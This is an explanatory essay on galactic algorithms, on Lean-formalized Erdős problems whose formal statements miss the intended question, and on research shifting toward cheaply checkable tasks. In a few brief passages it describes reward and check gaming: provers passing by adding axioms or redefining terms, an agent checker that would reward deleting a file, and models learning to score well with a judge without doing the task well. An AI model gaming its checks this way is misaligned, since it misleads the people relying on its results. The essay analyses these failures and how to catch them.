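Suppose an established method takes nᵃ steps and a new one takes K × nᵇ steps, where b is smaller than a. The new method wins once n^(a − b) exceeds K, so the crossover is at

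n = K^(1/(a − b)).

The table gives the number of rows at which a method with exponent 9/4 would overtake two older ones.

| K | Crossover with the school method, n³ | Crossover with Strassen's, n^2.807 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 240,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 5.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹² | 10¹⁶ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |

A double-precision matrix with 240,000 rows fills about 460 gigabytes, which a large server can hold. If K is a million, a matrix at the crossover with Strassen's method would fill 27 billion terabytes.

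The crossover is even more sensitive to the gap between the exponents. In August 2026 Dupont and colleagues lowered the bound on ω by 0.000162. If a method with the new exponent had a constant only twice as large as one with the old exponent, it would be faster only for matrices with more than 10^1,800 rows.

A crossover can also lie far below the sizes people use. Vitalik mentions a rumoured attack on elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption, that would take about n^(1/3) steps, where n is the number of points on the curve. For a typical curve, n is around 2²⁵⁶, and the standard attack takes about √n, or 2¹²⁸, steps. Even if K were a million, the rumoured attack would take several million times fewer steps. Vitalik expects that it would make attacks on some existing systems possible, though extremely expensive.

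### The exponent is 9/4

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI had an upper bound on the exponent below 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4 on 2 October. On 24 November OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, so no method can have a smaller exponent.

The October proof does not contain an algorithm. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, explains that it reaches the bound indirectly, through Strassen's abstract theory of tensors. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then found an explicit algorithm. He calls it "galactic" and its hidden constants "enormous".

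His construction shows where such constants come from. Its building block multiplies one polynomial A by several others, P₁ to P_{c+1}, using only c multiplications. The program computes the products A(Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁), shifts each by a suitable power of z, and adds them up. Everything in the middle cancels:

(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … = AP₁ − zᶜAP_{c+1}.

If c is large enough, the two remaining products occupy separate ranges of powers. The program reads off AP₁ and recovers the others one at a time. An empty stretch lies between the two, and Pass uses it to compute the middle coefficients of one more product. In all, c multiplications give c + 2 results, but the polynomials going in have to be slightly longer. The exponent depends on how these two effects compare, and with this building block it can be anything above

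(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

As c grows, the ratio of logarithms approaches 3/2 and the whole expression approaches 9/4. At c = 4 the expression is 2.56, already well below Strassen's exponent of 2.807.

The gain from a single use is too small to cover the construction's overheads, so Pass applies the building block in 2d separate variables at once. Each round of the resulting algorithm divides the number of rows by some factor Λ. It also multiplies the number of products by 64 and, for c = 4, the work on polynomials by up to about 2^(6d). To beat Strassen's exponent, a round therefore needs

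Λ^2.807 > 64 × 2^(6d), where Λ is about (1.5^(2d)/(d + 1))².

This first holds at d = 72, or 144 variables. The bounds in Pass's proof then require matrices with more than 10²²⁰ rows, and no other choice of c brings that below 10²⁰⁰. Beating the exponent of 2.371 from August requires more than 10^8,000 rows. A matrix with 10⁴⁰ rows has 10⁸⁰ entries, which is the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

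Pass set out to prove an exponent, so someone who cared about constants could perhaps find a much better one, and the theorem about ω doesn't rule that out. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) shows that these ingredients cannot lead to an exponent below 9/4, but this bound doesn't limit the constant.

The lower bound is similarly weak at practical sizes. According to Maier, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2. For n = 1,024, the bound is about 3 million, while the 48-product scheme, applied recursively, uses 255 million. Nobody knows how much of that gap a better scheme could close. The best earlier lower bound was roughly 2.5n², which the new one exceeds only when n is above about 625. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing.

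### Small schemes as a route to the limit

Repeating the 48-product scheme gives an exponent of about 2.79, well above 9/4. The next table shows the exponents that other product counts would give.

| Products for 4×4 matrices | Exponent, log₄ R |
|---|---|
| 49 (Strassen, applied twice) | 2.807 |
| 48 | 2.792 |
| 47 | 2.777 |
| 26 | 2.350 |
| 23 | 2.262 |
| 22 | 2.230 |

A 4×4 scheme with 22 products cannot exist, because its exponent would be below 9/4. To beat the bound of 2.371, a scheme would have needed 26 products. For ordinary numbers, more than half a century of work brought the count from 49 to 48.

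People have good reason to start with small cases. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a co-author of several of the bounds on ω, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that a person can hardly look at a 100×100 matrix and think of the best algorithm. Pass's result also guarantees that repeating a finite scheme can bring the exponent as close to 9/4 as anyone likes. But a program like AlphaTensor builds a scheme one product at a time, and it could not write down a scheme for a grid with 10²²⁰ rows. Both OpenAI and Pass reached 9/4 through identities that hold for polynomials of every length. A search over 4×4 schemes would have made no visible progress towards 9/4, even with a perfect score.

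### Savings inside a logarithm

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into frequencies. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, notes that every MRI scanner and mobile phone uses it. Since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), has taken on the order of N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI proved in November that the minimum number of operations grows like N√(log N), apart from a possible extra factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of log N.

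This result is about linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. The weights can be any constants, and every step counts the same regardless of its weights. The model ignores the time spent moving data and the effect of rounding, both of which matter a great deal on real machines.

Even if those costs were zero, there is little to gain. Leaving that extra factor aside, the new method improves on the FFT by a factor of √(log₂ N)/K, where K is again the ratio of the constants. For a million samples √(log₂ N) is about 4.5, and for a trillion it is 6.3. The crossover is at

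N = 2^(K²),

so a K of 10 already requires 2¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10³⁰. When OpenAI published its first, smaller improvement in October, Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, wrote that the FFT was no longer the fastest method "in some VERY theoretical sense".

OpenAI's October method for multiplying whole numbers saves even less. It takes on the order of n(log n)^(1−ε) steps for n-bit numbers, where ε is a small positive constant. If ε were 0.01 and K were 2, the crossover would be at n = 2^(2¹⁰⁰), a length that itself has about 10³⁰ binary digits. Vitalik calls this algorithm galactic too.

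Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, was far more interested in what the result meant for the theory. Most experts had believed that n log n was the best possible bound, and he called the new one "utterly ridiculous". He wrote that many of OpenAI's other results had at least been expected to be true.

### 3-SAT below exponential time

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has three parts, such as "x or y or not z". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero.

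OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026. The new running time is in the title of Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Here o(n) stands for any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows, however slowly.

Two invented running times show how much this leaves open. Compare each with an exponential method that takes 2^(0.4n) steps.

| New running time | Crossover | Steps at the crossover |
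|---|---|---|
| 2^(10√n) | 625 variables | 2²⁵⁰ |
| 2^(10n/log₂ n) | 34 million variables | about 2^(13 million) |

Either running time would refute the hypothesis, but in both cases the new method becomes faster only on inputs far too large for either method to handle. With matrices, by contrast, a moderate constant would have made the new method faster at sizes a real computer could handle.

The same thing can happen with a smaller exponential. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a method for Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. For a list of n numbers, the method takes on the order of 2^(0.49n) steps, while the textbook method takes about 2^(0.5n). If the new method's constant factor is a thousand times larger, it becomes faster only above about 1,000 numbers, where both methods need about 2⁴⁹⁸ steps.

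The refutation mainly affected other theorems. As Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or its stronger version, so their conclusions are no longer supported. Someone looking for a faster algorithm for one of those problems now has less reason to give up, even if nobody ever runs the new 3-SAT algorithm.

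### What people wanted to know

These results miss a goal only if the goal was faster computation. Most people who worked on ω wanted to know its value. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions about an exponent of two came down to "a sense of how the world should be". IFLScience quotes Renfei Zhou, who helped prove several of the recent bounds, as saying that the point of that work was to find out "how close to two you can come" and whether it was possible in theory. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI likewise presented its October release as new mathematical results.

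By that standard the work succeeded completely. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, calls ω a "central mystery of algorithms" dating from the late 1960s. He was even more surprised that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2, because he had expected that to be nearly as hard as separating P from NP. Maier adds that many algorithms for graphs and linear algebra have running times stated in terms of ω, and those running times now have definite values. He also thinks the result explains why earlier methods stalled near 2.37. That seems less convincing, since the bound still had room to fall to 2.25.

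Researchers sometimes blur the two goals. The paper by Dupont, Zhou and colleagues opens by citing machine learning and computer graphics as reasons to care about matrix multiplication, then improves the bound on ω only in the fourth decimal place. The introduction is accurate, but it could easily lead a reader to think that the new bound will help with graphics. Anyone who funded research on ω to speed up neural networks would have chosen a poor proxy. Sidebottom's timings suggest that the number of products in a small scheme would have been a much better one.

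## Checked proofs of statements that differ from the intended question

OpenAI released several of its 2026 results with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A proof can pass this check even if the formal statement differs from what the person who posed the problem wanted to know.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a theorem's statement and its proof are both code. A person or program builds the proof from steps called tactics, and after each step Lean lists the goals that remain. When none remain, the kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks the proof against the rules of logic. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing piece of proof, so a proof that contains it is incomplete.

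A program that searches for proofs could pass by adding the conclusion as an axiom or by redefining a term in the statement. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems by Adamczewski and Bloom, prevents this with a checker called Comparator. Comparator compares the submitted theorem, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. But it takes the trusted copy as given, so somebody still has to read that copy and decide whether it expresses the problem.

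### How a statement can miss the question

Leaving out one condition can make a famous problem trivial. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. If the formal statement omits "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes it.

A theorem also becomes trivial if nothing can satisfy its conditions, because any claim about all members of an empty collection is true. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, gives an example. A contributor who wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. In Lean, the coefficients above a polynomial's degree are zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Anyone could therefore have proved any claim about all such polynomials. The corrected definition applies the requirement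 only to powers up to the degree.

Definitions often fail at zero. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, at most C × nᵈ elements are within n steps of the starting point. The collection's first definition required this for n = 0 as well. Zero steps reach one element, the starting point, but C × 0ᵈ is zero whenever d is at least 1. The definition therefore excluded even the integers, where n steps of size 1 reach only 2n + 1 numbers. Division can cause similar problems. In Lean, 1/2 × 2 equals 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, because natural-number division rounds 1/2 down to 0.

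Sometimes the formal statement is a sensible but weaker problem with the same name. Problem 138 on the Erdős Problems website is about the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to N with two colours gives some k equally spaced numbers the same colour. The main question is whether W(k)^(1/k) grows without limit. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines language models with Lean, proved that W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit. This is a much weaker result about how fast W(k) grows. The gaps between consecutive squares also grow without limit, yet (k²)^(1/k) tends to 1. The team marked the result as a variant, which Erdős had also posed, and the main problem remained open.

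### Problem 124

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a proof-finding system from the company Harmonic, on Problem 124. Within hours it produced a proof in Lean.

The problem concerns lists of bases d for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, such as 3, 4 and 7, where 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

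The difficulty depends on whether the sums may use the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. If they may, a known result called Brown's criterion settles the question. Put all the powers in order, starting with 1. If no power exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1, the list can produce every positive whole number. For any power x in the list, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the smaller powers therefore add up to at least

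(x − 1) × (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ x − 1,

which is what the criterion requires. In the harder version, the bases have no common factor and the sums may use only powers above some chosen point. Without the 1s, the smaller powers no longer add up to enough, and the argument fails.

Terence Tao, in a post quoted on Hacker News, explained that Erdős stated the problem in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, which nobody had noticed before Aristotle found the proof. The main fault was therefore in the source. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as believing that he faithfully formalized a strengthened version of the conjecture on the website. The Lean statement initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use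 it.

Lean users discussed the result the same day in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Kevin Buzzard wrote that before everyone went crazy, somebody who cared about Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, replied that the proof was correct, but that the AI had solved the easier of two versions and its solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He considered the solved version comparable to competition problems. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. But he also noted that Erdős and his co-authors did not mention the easy argument in their 1996 paper, which suggests that they overlooked it.

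### Cases where a repaired question was solved

Problem 728 is about whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. The question is whether a + b can exceed n by more than C log n, for any constant C, while a and b both stay above a fixed fraction of n. When that fraction is less than 1, the problem as written has an easy answer, a = b = n, because both products are then n! × n! and a + b exceeds n by n.

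Contributors to the website concluded that Erdős must have wanted an excess of roughly C log n, so they added an upper limit of the same form. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used AI tools to prove the repaired version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains Aristotle's Lean proof in ordinary mathematical language. Tao called the result a solution "in the spirit of the problem", as the community had reconstructed it.

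AlphaProof Nexus exposed an ambiguity in the word "density" in part (i) of Problem 741. The question is whether any set A whose sums of pairs have positive density can be split into two parts so that the sums of pairs within each part also have positive density. The natural density of a set is the limit of the set's share of the numbers from 1 to N as N grows. For some sets the share keeps rising and falling, so no limit exists. One can then use the upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, or the lower density, the lowest such level. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the system disproved the statement for natural density and proved it for upper density, while the question for lower density remains open.

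In a list of problems, the mathematician Ben Green asked whether two families of functions are the same. The system first solved a formal version of the question for real-valued functions, but Green said he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system answered Green's question by proving that the counterexample worked.

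### How often the two differ

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and reported nine solved. Their experts checked each statement against the original conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom later found that the nine statements came from seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved. The Erdős Problems website also marks Problem 741 as solved, but the other two remained open because the system had proved only some parts or a variant.

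Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, found a much larger gap. Their system, Aletheia, wrote ordinary proofs instead of Lean code for 700 problems that the website listed as open. Human mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of the answers.

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
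| Correct, for the intended problem | 13 |

A proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments but accepted faithful Lean versions of the other 63. About four fifths of those 63 answered the wrong question, mainly because nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions. A system with that information would probably make this mistake less often.

The public record is not enough to estimate how often checked proofs miss the intended question. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallied the entries in Tao's wiki of AI contributions up to June and found 184 problems with a recorded formalization and 77 with an AI-assisted literature search. These figures measure activity and include formalizations of results that people had already proved. The survey warns that proving a weakened formal statement doesn't settle the intended conjecture.

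The best measurement comes from an audit in *Formal Conjectures*, in which reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen statements and found at least 14 unfaithful. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. None of the 100 were open problems, and 34 were simple tests of definitions. The collection includes statements written by people and by machines, so 14% is not an error rate for machine-written statements alone.

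Even a few weak statements can account for many of a search's successes, because they are the easiest to prove. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 open problems have a trivial loophole. A system that solves all 20 and 2.5% of the rest, roughly AlphaProof Nexus's success rate, returns about 45 proofs, 20 of which don't answer the intended question. A stronger system that solved all 20 and a fifth of the rest would return 216 proofs, and less than a tenth of them would have this flaw. The share of misleading successes should therefore fall as systems improve, even if nobody writes better statements.

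### Programs proved against incomplete specifications

A program's specification can also omit something obvious. Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If it must also contain the same values, a program can still turn 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3, 3. To exclude all these programs, the specification must require each value to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input.

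A specification can also be vacuous. Some proofs about programs establish only partial correctness, meaning that if the program finishes, its answer is right. A program that runs forever never gives a wrong answer, so it satisfies every specification of this kind. Assumptions about the input can have a similar effect, because the proof guarantees nothing when they fail. This happened with the comparison functions that led LLVM to withdraw its faster sort.

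### Catching unfaithful statements

One defence is to test definitions on cases where the answer is known. The DeepMind collection contains 2,144 such test statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model translate 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean. Before AlphaProof Nexus attempted each conjecture, it had to prove that the definitions gave the right first few terms. A wrong definition can match those terms and differ later, so people also reviewed the successes by hand. They confirmed 44 conjectures as both correctly stated and newly proved.

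Proof searches are good at finding mistakes. The collection's maintainers regularly run provers on its statements and inspect any surprising proof or disproof. By the time of the paper, they had fixed 291 unfaithful statements. About 87% of the errors arose in translation, and only 16 came from a mistake in the source. But this method mostly finds statements that are too easy or plainly false, so a weakened problem that is still hard can remain in the collection for a long time.

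Human review is reliable but slow. Feng and colleagues say that their longest and most arduous step was checking whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. A participant in Zulip Chat Archive (2026) recalled arguing for machine formalization on a project and losing the argument because checking the statements would have taken too much effort. Bloom himself reviewed all 18 machine-written statements in *FrontierMath Erdős*. When a problem allowed several readings, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

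That work becomes useful when someone finds a proof. In the benchmark's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 74 and proved Problem 126. In further attempts it disproved Problem 1, which Erdős had called perhaps his first serious problem. *Formal Conjectures* also reports that its existing statements helped to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. People had written that statement before anyone found the counterexample, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit.

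### Faults in the original question

Formalization can also improve a question. Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to write the question in Lean showed that it needed more conditions. For example, if one such power divides every value of f, the answer is plainly no. The website now states those conditions.

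Even an exact copy of the source can miss the intended question. Aletheia found a correct and nontrivial solution to Problem 75 as the website stated it. The website had transcribed the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts told the team that Erdős's wording in the paper was flawed.

The most prominent dispute of this kind is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can, with a Lean version whose statement came almost unchanged from the DeepMind collection. The proof uses a carefully constructed external force, which the official problem allows as one of its options.

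Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts think of the problem without such a force. Days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians proved that its method cannot work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the Clay problem was settled but that "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach behind the proof, defended including a force, since every known fluid is subject to one. The Lean proof does not resolve their disagreement about which question matters.

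## Whether research moves toward what is cheap to check exactly

Some mathematicians and AI researchers claim that when only some areas of research have easy, exact checks, effort, training and prestige move to those areas, whether or not they matter most. They think this steers whole fields, because experts can argue for years about which questions matter but not about whether a proof passes Lean.

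The claim that research drifts toward what is easy to check exactly has at least three versions. One is that AI developers mostly teach models skills that a program can score. Another is that scientists choose problems because a machine can check the solutions. A third is that people come to treat a checked result as success even when they had wanted something else from it. Evidence for one version is often poor evidence for the others.

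Moving toward research that is easy to check can be a good choice. If easy checking lets a research group get three times as many results from a year's work, the move is worthwhile as long as each result is worth more than a third of a result elsewhere. The worry is that people move without asking whether their results meet that condition. Other areas also lose nothing if the growth comes from new people and new money. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teachers' pay, rewarding one task harmed another only when the two competed for effort.

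### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program scores each of the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives a simple version of the reward, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise.

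In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each problem several times. Each answer then gets the value

(reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the method makes the model more likely to write answers like the two correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

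One pass through 10,000 problems takes 80,000 checks. A computer can compare that many numbers in moments, while an expert who needed ten minutes for each answer would take more than 13,000 hours. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes checking as a strict bottleneck on training for tasks that need human annotators or large models as judges.

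The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can verify the result. A Sudoku solution is easy to check, but testing a new diet takes years, even though anyone can propose one in a second. Wei lists five conditions: everyone must agree on what a good solution is, a check must take seconds, many checks must be able to run at once, the score must closely track the solution's quality, and it should rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects AI to have a "jagged edge", performing much better on verifiable tasks than on others.

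His reasoning about training is limited but sound, since GRPO cannot run without a score. His evidence is weaker. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, but he also says that virtually all the popular ones from the past ten years are easy to verify, and that hard-to-verify ones would struggle to become popular. Because these benchmarks include almost no hard-to-verify tasks, they can't show that AI does worse on such tasks.

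An exact check also doesn't guarantee Wei's condition that the score track quality. A computer can quickly check many matrix multiplication schemes and rank them by how many multiplications they use, but that ranking doesn't account for rounding error.

Wei notes that developers can make more tasks checkable by preparing an answer key or good test cases in advance. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes doing this for AI agents that operate software through the screen. Writing such tasks by hand is expensive, so the team generated them automatically, each with a checking program that had to return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a correctly finished one.

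A checker can pass both tests without capturing its instruction. For example, a checker for "rename this file" could pass by looking only at whether the old name is gone, but it would also reward an agent that deleted the file. The team therefore added a stage that tests whether each checker captures its instruction and repairs those that don't.

### How far the gains carry over

Training's concentration on checkable tasks would matter little if skill at them carried over to everything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested in two ways whether skill in mathematics does. They first compared more than 20 openly available models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. Gains carried over more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.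 But these models also differed in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't establish why.

The team then ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's solutions, and the team kept only solutions with a correct final answer. Another learned by GRPO, with a correct answer as the only reward. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

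| Tests | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and code | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both copies learned from answers that had passed the same kind of check. One lost more than half of its ability on the non-reasoning tests and the other improved, so the training method strongly affected skills that the check did not measure. For this model, the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics caused the wider gains. But the gains were uneven. About 60% of the improvement on the non-reasoning tests came from one test of conversational questions, where the base model had scored only 10. The instruction-following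 score rose from 69.2 to 70.0.

Every test in the study also has answers that a program can score. The results therefore show that skill can spread from one checkable task to another, but they don't show whether the model became better at writing a letter or giving advice. This is hard to find out, because measuring progress on uncheckable tasks requires some way to score them.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, concludes that how well the tools do depends on whether someone can check the result, not on how hard the task is. The tools are strong where there is a test suite to run or a crash to reproduce. They are less reliable at writing accurate documentation or matching a designer's intent, where mistakes look acceptable and are hard to find. The review adds that benchmarks measure the checkable part of the work and so overstate how useful the tools are for the rest.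 Its conclusions rest on other people's studies, and checkable tasks may also be the ones with the most training data, which could explain some of the difference.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It found that the development of AI agents centres on programming, while most human work and economic value lie elsewhere. One possible reason is that code is easy to check. Others are that the people who build agents are programmers themselves, that code is plentiful, and that companies pay well for it.

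Researchers have also found ways to train on tasks without exact checks. *Writing-Zero* trains a judge model to compare two pieces of creative writing and explain its preference, then uses the judge's verdicts to train a writing model. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can check exactly. The program checks only whether the model chose the option somebody marked as better, and choosing the better story is a different skill from writing a good one.

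*CAPE* (2025) uses judge models trained on explicit rubrics, or written lists of what a good answer must contain. It cites work by Su and colleagues, who found that different models largely agreed when judging medical, chemistry and economics answers against an expert's reference answer. This agreement is encouraging, but the models could still share a mistake. Su and colleagues also found that simple rules could check the answers to only 60.3% of the mathematics problems they analysed, so developers who rely on such rules leave out a large part of even mathematics.

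These methods weaken the prediction that training will stay with exactly checkable tasks. But their scores are less reliable, so a model can learn to score well with the judge without writing well, just as the simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping.

### What scientists choose to study

The largest study of AI and the choice of research topics is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified 310,957 of these papers (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

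To measure breadth, the team converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. This measure depends on the most extreme paper in each batch, but AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, which tracked how evenly papers spread over topics. Papers that cited the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite each other.

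Individual scientists still had good reason to use AI. Those who did published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

Hao and colleagues say that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study. Their measurements support only the conclusion that papers using AI cover a smaller range of topics than papers that don't. The same might well be true of papers that share any other family of methods. Papers using AI also make up less than 1% of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that amount. The team acknowledges that it cannot fully establish cause.

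It did look at why AI use was higher in some topics than others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to AI use, while the availability of data seemed to matter a good deal. This resembles the drift claim, with plentiful data in place of easy checks. The two may often go together, since researchers can score a model's predictions against held-back data, but the study didn't measure how easy results were to check. It also left out mathematics and computer science, where exact checks are most common.

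Mathematics research seems to be growing in almost every area. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post their work before publication. Its mathematics section listed 47,127 papers from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. Other fields grew too, so they compared mathematics with a weighted mix of 18 other arXiv sections that had tracked it closely from 2018 to 2025. This mix predicted 42,113 papers, and the actual count was 11.9% higher.

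The excess is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. When the team applied the method to the same months of the three previous years, its errors ranged from −6.6% to 1.9%. The method can show only that there was an unusual surge. Nee and colleagues use other evidence to argue that its timing fits the spread of AI.

Of 30 subfields of mathematics, 29 grew, so mathematicians have not abandoned whole subjects for the ones machines handle best. But some subjects may have grown much more than others, and the counts don't show which questions people chose within each subject. Output per person changed more visibly, with the share of authors who posted at least ten papers in the eight months rising from 0.21% to 0.49%.

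A more direct test would compare subfields of mathematics, because Lean's library of formal mathematics covers some far better than others. If research moves toward what is easy to check, the well-covered subfields should have grown fastest since AI systems learned to write Lean proofs. Even if they did, researchers would have to rule out the possibility that people formalized the most active subfields first.

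### What counts as success in mathematics

Mathematicians have made a similar complaint in two declarations. One is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published in June 2026 and the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It warns that a question's suitability for automation may come to matter more than experts' judgement of its significance. Hiring, funding and recognition could then favour problems that AI can address.

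The declaration also explains why the subject attracts AI companies. A computer can check formal proofs without human help, so a developer can generate vast numbers of problems and use the results of the checks as training feedback. Companies often assume that skill at proving theorems will extend to general reasoning. Huan and colleagues' experiment gives that assumption some support, but it used problems with short answers rather than proofs.

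The second declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. All 25 of its original signatories have won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It objects to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark and calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding".

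They argue that the proxy used to work. Solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can now produce the solution first, and a company may announce it before anyone has isolated the ideas or credited earlier work. Supervisors similarly give students problems to develop their skills. If a machine solves the problem instead, the theorem is just as true, but the student has learned nothing. This is close to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

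The complaint holds under any theory of what understanding is, as long as mathematicians want something from a proof besides knowing that a statement is true. Tao made the same point about goals before the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, in the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026). He wanted mathematicians to be more aware of all their broader goals, "not just the ones that can be efficiently resolved by computers".

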